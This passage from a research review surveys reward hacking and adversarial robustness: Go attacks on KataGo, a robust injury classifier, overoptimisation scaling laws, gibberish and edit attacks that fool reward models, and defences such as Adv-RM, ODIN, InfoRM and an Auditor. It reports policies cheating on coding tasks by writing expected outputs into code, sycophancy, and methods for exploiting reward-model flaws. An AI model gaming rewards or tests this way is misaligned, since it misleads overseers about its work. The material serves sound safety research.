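In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network of similar depth on a million games between strong human players. Both networks played the original ring attacker in 720 games, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring pattern. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed network lost 23.9%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games, which may explain part of the difference.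 More importantly, the attacker was not adapted to either network. KataGo had become immune to the same attacker by training on hand-made positions, but new attackers still beat it.

### The balance of costs

The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. If an attacker was trained starting from an earlier one, the last column also includes the compute used to train the earlier one.

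| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
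| Nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure reflects how little training the transformer had received. The attacker's additional training took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's 563, but the original attacker had already used about four times as much compute as the transformer. The experiment is good evidence that changing the architecture does not remove the weakness, but poor evidence of how much compute an attacker would need to find it from scratch.

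Adversarial training did make new attacks harder to find, at least against a defender with a large search budget. For the fresh attacker, going from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation, whereas the original attacker had moved on to high visits rapidly. Defending against a known attacker also took much less computation than training the attackers, with totals of 282 and 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds. The training reduced ordinary strength only slightly. The ninth defender lost 66% of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits but was still much stronger than any human player.

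Tseng and colleagues conclude that a defender might become fully robust by training on a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is that finding each new attack takes about 18 times as much compute as defending against it. They suggest finding attacks with less compute, training with a varied population of players, and letting defenders keep updating while an attacker is learning.

The balance may favour the attacker more for a reward model than it did in Go. Developers need extra resources to create attackers to train against, but the policy's ordinary training is itself an attack and needs none. Most of the protection in Go also came from combining adversarial training with search. Every defender remained vulnerable at the lowest search budgets, and a reward model that scores an answer in a single pass is more like KataGo with little or no search. However, a KL penalty or a short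 training run places limits on a policy that the Go attackers did not face.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

Text gives an attacker even more freedom than Go, and no rule determines who has won. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this setting in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. An attacker could write any story and any continuation, as long as human labellers agreed that the continuation introduced an injury.

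The team first trained a classifier with 304 million weights on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly based on fan fiction, and then ran three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors wrote 1,492 new training examples by hand, the language model GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases, and contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a software tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

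Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions of it. But the examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

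Adversarial training hardly changed error rates on ordinary text. On about 100,000 new passages, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. They wrongly rejected 25.5% and 24.5% of the harmless passages, respectively, because the team rejected any passage with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold. Readers still liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones. However, the test could not have shown much benefit from the training, because the original classifier missed so few injuries. Halving the true miss rate would have cut the expected misses from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

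*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Ziegler posted under a username a few months later, is more critical. A colleague took only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Most of those examples were borderline injuries, because the contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than serious failures.

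Ziegler also thought a larger classifier and more frequent retraining might have helped. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and retraining would have forced them to look for others. But the nine rounds in Go used this kind of repeated retraining, and new attackers still succeeded. Doubling the time per attack is also a modest gain against an automated search, which can run for twice as long.

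### Chat models

Adversarial training of chat models usually alternates between finding requests that elicit harmful answers and training the model to handle them safely. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead trained an attacking model and a chat model at the same time, so that each kept adapting to the other. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the rate of harmful answers on one fixed set of adversarial requests from 31.6% to 4.7%. Under three adaptive attacks, the rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25%, and the highest remaining rate was for a kind of attack that the training had deliberately left out. Most scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same or improved. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test but rose slightly in another.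 Both are small open models, so companies' much larger chat models could respond differently to the same training.

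## Measuring how optimisation exploits a reward model

The rules of Go determine who has won, but a high score from a reward model can come from either a good answer or an exploited error in the model. Telling the two apart requires a more accurate judge than the reward model. People could fill this role, but tracking a policy's true quality throughout training, for many reward models, would require more human labels than most researchers can afford.

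### A large reward model as the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion weights, the gold judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised answers against one of the small models, whose score is the proxy reward, and recorded the gold judge's score for the same answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold judge is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

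They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

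Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a KL of 1.40 and a d of 1.18, while choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.91 and 2.43.

### The overoptimisation curves

The gold reward rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means the gains erode sooner.

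For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gold reward of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4, or about the best of 148 answers. Choosing the best of 10 would give a gold reward of 0.83, and choosing the best of 60,000 would give 0.66, although the last choice would have the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a d of about 2.7.

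Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted those results about equally well.

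Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike.

Simple noise in the proxy would not cause the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 2 points above average in gold reward. Half of the apparent gain is false, but gold reward still rises with proxy reward. A decline requires either rare errors much larger than a bell curve would produce or errors that grow as answers become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to the second kind, and give a bias towards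 length as an example.

### How model size and data shift the curve

Larger reward models delay the decline in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the best-of-n example, halving β alone would double both the distance to the peak and its height. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

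More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the peak gold reward grows as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold judge with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The results therefore show that growth is slow, but do not establish its exact form.

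Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The estimate is rough, partly because Aouad and colleagues added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. They also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

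Some errors may also remain however much data of the same kind is added. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that the gap between proxy and gold reward can grow without bound even if the reward model fits its comparisons perfectly.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Policies in these experiments start from ordinary language and mostly stay near it. Earlier automated attacks on reward models, such as Adv-RM, also kept to readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, deliberately moved the search elsewhere. Their attack repeats four steps:

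1. A language model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A program swaps every token for another one according to a fixed table, which turns the answer into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers whose scrambled versions score well.

One table shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. The attack had no access to the reward model's weights or gradients. The main target, a Skywork model built on Llama, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how often reward models prefer the better answer. The results table gives average scores on 100 prompts for this model and a similar one built on Qwen.

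| Text | Score from Llama-based model | Score from Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

All 800 answers from the shuffled-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based model outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The attack's answers consisted of fragments such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated among scraps of several languages. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a 26-point lead means a person would prefer GPT-5's answer less than once in a hundred billion comparisons.

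Random tokens did not score well, so the reward model was not simply overrating unfamiliar text. The scrambled answers also scored low before the language model had any training, averaging −18.15, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The table of swaps stayed the same throughout, so the rise to +43.78 came from the search. High-scoring gibberish is rare, and its score can depend on the whole sequence. With mismatched vocabularies, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about +7 on average, while all 2,048 scored above +30.

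Zhang and colleagues ran the attack without a KL penalty, which would heavily penalise an ordinary policy for writing such text. Suppose the starting model gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that writes this text nearly every time would incur a penalty of β × 2,048 × log 1,000, or about 14,000β, which exceeds the 26 points it gains for any β above about 0.002. An ordinary policy would also rarely produce such text to begin with, because it has no table to scramble its words. The attack therefore proves that the reward model has enormous errors, but not that normal training would find them.

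### Readable answers with rewarded flaws

A policy can reach fluent but flawed answers much more easily. RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs introduced in *HARVE*, tests whether reward models prefer such answers to good ones. It covers 13 patterns of exploitation. For eight of these, two lawyers drafted or revised legal questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and style, and law students checked the pairs. The other five patterns come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether a judge notices when an answer doesn't follow the instructions it was given.

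The eight reward models gave the good answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their results varied much more on individual patterns.

| Pattern | What the flawed answer does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge stripping | States uncertain legal conclusions as certain | 21.4% | 77.1% |
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
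| Instruction drift | Follows an altered version of the instruction | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Missing elements | Leaves out part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong side | 87.1% | 100% |

Larger models were not always more robust. A model with 20 billion weights averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%. A reward model that prefers the answer with the hedges removed four times in five would push a policy towards overconfidence. A KL penalty would do little to discourage this, because dropping "likely" or "generally" changes ordinary writing only slightly. But the benchmark does not search for flaws, so it can reveal only those its designers thought of, and the study did not check whether low scores lead to worse policies.

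### Which measurement best predicts harm

The gibberish attack measures whether a search can find nonsense that scores highly. RewardHackBench measures whether a reward model gives higher scores to readable answers with known flaws. The gold and proxy curves measure how soon ordinary optimisation starts to make answers worse, whatever flaws it exploits. Of the three, the curves have the best evidence of predicting harm in practice.

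*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-n selection to compute such curves for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems. It summarised each model by the area between its gold and proxy curves, divided by the area under the gold curve. This ratio explained over 70% of the variation in how well policies did after reinforcement learning. It also predicted best-of-64 results, which is less impressive because the curves themselves come from best-of-n selection.

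Pairs in the style of RewardBench explained only 1–3% of the variation in the same number. These pairs set short human solutions against long machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by style. When Kim and colleagues compared three correct and three incorrect answers from various language models, the share rose to 84–94%. A well-designed set of answers can therefore replace measuring the curve, which took more than 500,000 runs of a reward model.

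Outside mathematics, accuracy on pairs is a weaker guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-n results, but that the results of reinforcement learning also depend on whether the policy and reward model come from the same family of language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models. No version of accuracy they tried correlated above 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and some correlations were negative.

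Shang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified policy, that errors barely matter if they affect only answers that the starting policy almost never gives. This supports treating the gibberish result as a poor predictor of ordinary harm. But the proof covers a fixed amount of training, and those answers must be rarer for the result to hold over longer training. When the researchers' accuracy measure gave less weight to errors on improbable answers, its predictions did not consistently improve.

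Ordinary training also reveals flaws that nobody had thought to test for. In one run described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the policy exploited a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Overoptimisation can also happen quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to predict only an expert model's numerical scores, and policies overoptimised it within 200 training steps in every round.

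### What a machine judge cannot show

A gold judge can reveal only the proxy errors that it does not share. One question in the experiments of Gao and colleagues was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold judge scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles at 0.55. The proxy scored them at 0.23 and 0.95. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one therefore counts as an improvement on both measures.

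The two judges are likely to share such errors, because both were GPT-3 models and the proxy was trained on the gold judge's labels. The measured curve could then show the peak later than it really occurs. Human labellers also make mistakes, and may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. A gold judge that imitates their choices will reward such answers too. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

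Stiennon and colleagues saw the decline with human labellers in 2020, so it is not an artefact of machine judges. The location of the peak when people do the judging remains uncertain. Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the correctness of the final answer as a second gold measure, but that is possible only for tasks where a program can check the answer, which have the least need for a learned reward.

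## Experiments that train or rebuild reward models to resist exploitation

One way to repair a reward model that overrates bad answers is to find such answers and train the model to score them lower. Amodei and colleagues outlined a version of this in 2016. Someone has to decide which high-scoring answers are bad, though, and asking people is slow and expensive. More recent methods instead use a second reward model, answers already known to be worse, or a detector. Other methods change the reward model's structure so that it depends less on cues a policy can fake.

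### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model in place of a human judge. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes:

1. Choose a target reward model R₁ and a second one R₂, and rescale both so that their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. An answer earns R₁ − λR₂ if its R₁ score is above the starting model's average for that prompt. All other answers earn less than this.
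3. Keep the answers that pass this threshold and cause unusually strong disagreement, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
4. Pair each of them with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average, and mark the ordinary answer as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
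6. Attack the new model and repeat.

The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. Suppose the two models score one answer at 1 and −3, and another at 7 and 3. Both gaps are 4, but both models score the second answer highly, so it may well be good. With λ = 10, the first answer gets a reward of 31 and the second gets −23. In an experiment with a gold judge, the attack succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts, compared with 16.4% when the two models had equal weight and 0% without the threshold in step 2.

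Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Example of a rewarded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
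| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

Human judges found that policies that had simply trained too long against a reward model fooled it only 18–24% of the time. The 24% in the table may be an underestimate because the judge model and the Llama-Nemotron reward model belong to the same family and could share errors.

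The researchers did not retrain these three models. They tested the defence on reward models with 8 billion weights, then trained policies against them. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward training. But in the experiment with a gold judge, its best quality was only slightly higher. Adv-RM therefore mainly helps developers who cannot tell when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

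Training with two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 hours on A100 processors. Ordinary training took 224 hours, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This is encouraging, but the new attackers were still trained to find answers on which two reward models disagree. If both models wrongly give an answer a score of 3, the attacker gets a reward of 3 − 30 = −27 and learns to avoid that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attack misses these shared errors. There could be many of them, because in the experiment with a gold judge the two reward models were trained on the same data in a different order, so both could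 learn any bias in that data.

### Training against several kinds of edit

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the need for a second reward model by starting from answers that are already known to be worse. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three rejected ones, and edited the rejected answers until they outscored the good one. The search kept the 16 best versions at each step, tried 16 edits of each, and continued for up to 512 steps. It used three kinds of edit:

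- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters or words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's gradient to choose replacement tokens.
- Language-model swaps replace words with ones that a separate language model finds plausible in context.

In another attack, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any rise in score as a success.

To make a reward model more robust, they altered each training answer y with a single edit to get ỹ, and added a penalty whenever the altered version scored higher:

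w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))².

They also tried a one-step form of PGD, which shifts the vectors that represent the tokens instead of the tokens themselves. The combined method uses simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and PGD. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against reward models with 3 billion weights.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
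|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training helped against the attacks it included and lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons by less than half a point. But language-model swaps, which were not part of the training, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though the average number of edits they needed rose from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues chose a large search budget because a small one makes reward models look more robust than they are.

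After combined training, language-model swaps beat the gradient-guided attack by 32 points, even though they need no access to the reward model's weights. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign that a defence hides its gradients. However, the swaps were already ahead by 4 points before the training, so the language model may simply suggest better replacements. Either way, 64.7% overstates the protection because an attacker can choose the stronger method.

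Tamber and colleagues also measured how well training against one attack transfers to others. They trained each reward model at several strengths, counted the edits needed to defeat it on each prompt, and calculated the Spearman correlation between training strength and number of edits, which is 1 if stronger training always means more edits and about 0 if there is no consistent trend. For training on gradient-guided swaps, the correlation was 0.87 against the same attack, 0.91 against simple edits and 0.72 against language-model swaps. Training on PGD transferred less well, with correlations of 0.40 against simple edits and 0.17 against language-model swaps.

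The correlation for language-model swaps was high (0.72), but the effect was small. At medium strength this training reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

The last experiment trained policies with 8 billion weights against either ordinary reward models or ones hardened by combined training. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained against the hardened reward model 46.3% of the time and the other policy 42.6% of the time; the rest were ties. With double the penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The policies trained against hardened models also stayed closer to the starting model, which is consistent with less reward hacking but could also mean that they had less to learn.

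### A hacker and a detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the Auditor. It reads the values in the reward model's last internal layer and outputs A, the estimated probability that an answer is genuinely good. A language model called the Hacker trains at the same time, with the reward

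r(x, y) + λ log A

and a KL penalty. An answer with A = 0.9 loses only about 0.1λ, while one with A = 0.01 loses 4.6λ. The Hacker therefore looks for answers that score highly without alarming the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps learning from the answers that got past it.

The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred. Examples of exploitation are harder to find, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. Beigi and colleagues treat the internal values of each answer as a point, and compare the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. They label the Hacker's answer an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer and lies in a different direction.

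This avoids human labelling, but a better answer of an unfamiliar kind could also meet both conditions. In tests, the Auditor wrongly flagged only 4–7% of genuine answers. But those answers came from the original comparisons, so the tests do not measure how often it wrongly flags good answers unlike any in the data.

Once trained, the Auditor stays fixed, and a new policy trains on the reward r(x, y) · A^γ. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero, so developers must first put them on a positive scale. Otherwise, multiplying a negative score by a small A^γ would raise it.

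One test used programming tasks in which the policy could see the unit tests and cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. The policy, based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, cheated 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after ordinary training, and 18.4% after training in which the Auditor adjusted its reward. The policy trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more held-out problems than the one trained without it.

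The Auditor could also distinguish genuine from exploitative answers when the reward model gave both similarly high scores. On 500 such answers of each kind, the reward model averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploitative ones, while the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal values therefore contained information about exploitation that its final score did not reflect.

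Detection transferred poorly to a very different kind of exploitation. Auditors trained on sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of giving the right answer) scored 0.58 at detecting cheating in code, and those trained on excess length scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A developer would therefore need examples of each broad type of exploitation, including types that have not yet appeared.

### Unrelated answers as training data

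A cheaper way to get bad answers is to borrow good ones from other prompts. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, start from the observation that both answers in an ordinary comparison are about the prompt. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words and ignoring the prompt. They therefore add comparisons that follow two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt.
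- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question now loses the comparison, so length and formatting predict the label less well. The method works even for cues that nobody has identified. Each original comparison yields 14 new ones, most of them too easy to be useful. The researchers randomly sampled half of the new comparisons and kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

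Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the trained policy's win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became 29% shorter on average.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training answers. The new reward model was less likely than an ordinary one to select answers with this phrase. But the method was designed for cues like this one, which have nothing to do with the prompt. A policy can also exploit flaws in relevant answers, such as a confident tone or a made-up source, and comparisons with off-topic answers do little to stop the reward model from favouring these. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates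 synthetic answers to separate the attributes that determine quality from those that merely accompany it, which could in principle address such flaws.

### Separate heads for length and quality

If designers already know which cue a policy will exploit, they can give it its own output. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replace the reward model's final linear layer with two, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of their outputs has to predict people's choices. An additional loss is

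|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where r_Q and r_L are the two outputs, L is the number of tokens and ρ is the ordinary correlation. Its lowest value is −1, when the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output does not follow it at all. Another term pushes the two layers' weights towards right angles. The policy then trains on the quality output alone.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias may remain within individual comparisons, because when people preferred the shorter answer, the new reward model ranked it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. Eight students compared policies that wrote answers of similar length and preferred those trained with ODIN. The method only works on cues that a program can measure, such as length, which excludes overconfidence.

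### Information bottlenecks

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to remove irrelevant cues without specifying them. Their reward model represents each answer as a set of internal values, each with its own normal distribution, and computes the score from a random sample of those values. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises the KL divergence of each distribution from a standard normal. A value with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 adds a penalty of 2, while one that ignores the answer can match the standard normal and add none. Bayes by Backprop makes a similar trade-off, but its distributions describe the network's weights.

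Miao and colleagues tested this in simulations with a gold judge of 7 billion weights. When they trained against an ordinary reward model with 1.4 billion weights, the gold reward eventually fell, especially when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With the bottleneck, the gold reward kept rising throughout training, with or without the wrong labels.

The bottleneck removes information that does not help predict the labels, but information can predict the labels without reflecting quality. For example, if the people who labelled the data favoured longer answers, the bottleneck would keep that length bias. It should help most with cues that a reward model has picked up by chance from noisy data.

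InfoRM can also help detect reward hacking. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found across four language models and 15 datasets that InfoRM's internal values for hacked answers were far from those for the starting model's answers. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and accounts for correlations between values. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be that far away, and use the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training. They also reduce the reward as this distance grows. This restricts the policy less than a KL penalty does, because the policy can change its wording without changing these values.

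However, once the penalty is part of the reward, training can push the policy towards bad answers that stay close to the ordinary ones, much as PGD+ found counterexamples with low uncertainty.

### Merged experts

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build a reward model by copying some of a language model's layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token with a fixed weight, usually 0.75, and a small routing network chooses two, four or six of the other seven to share the remaining weight. After training the model on human comparisons, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one ordinary network by taking a weighted average of their parameters. They hope that averaging weakens the quirks of individual experts.

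The merged model took twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model but ran at the same speed, while an ensemble of four reward models took four times as long to run. With the merged model, the gold reward still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above the level reached with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4.1 nano judged comparisons between the resulting policies. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 36.4% of comparisons and lost 21.3% against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Against a policy trained on the average score of four reward models, the six-expert policy won 22.0% and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

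All the reward models had 1.5 billion weights or fewer, and the ordinary ones were sometimes very weak. One agreed with people's choices about helpfulness only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gold judge was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their mistakes. Larger reward models and a more independent judge would provide a better test.

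### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* repairs a finished reward model without any further training. It edits the weights w of the final linear layer, which gives the score r = w · h from the last internal values h. For each pattern of exploitation, the method takes pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed answer and averages the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gives a direction associated with the flaw. The edit is then

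w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose h has two values, w is (0.6, 0.8), and the first value marks the flaw. With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 0.8), so the first value no longer matters. With α = 1.25, they are (−0.15, 0.8), so the flaw now lowers the score. The strengths chosen for the eight reward models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edit always went beyond removing the flaw's influence.

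On new examples of the three or four patterns chosen for each model, the share of pairs in which the model scored the good answer higher rose by 15 to 36 percentage points. Editing worked better than retraining on the same examples for all eight models. On the other patterns, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. *HARVE* did not train any policies against the edited models. Such a policy may exploit directions other than the few that were edited, since the last layer of a reward model usually has thousands.

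### How the defences compare under attack

Beigi and colleagues tested several of these defences on the same tasks. The table shows their results for the Llama policy with 8 billion weights. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy agreed with a user who disputed a correct answer, and length is in tokens.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length | Cheating in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
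| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 192 | 38.2% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best on every measure, though its designers ran the comparison and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to the fact that it misses flaws its reward models share, and two models trained on the same data will probably both reward sycophancy.

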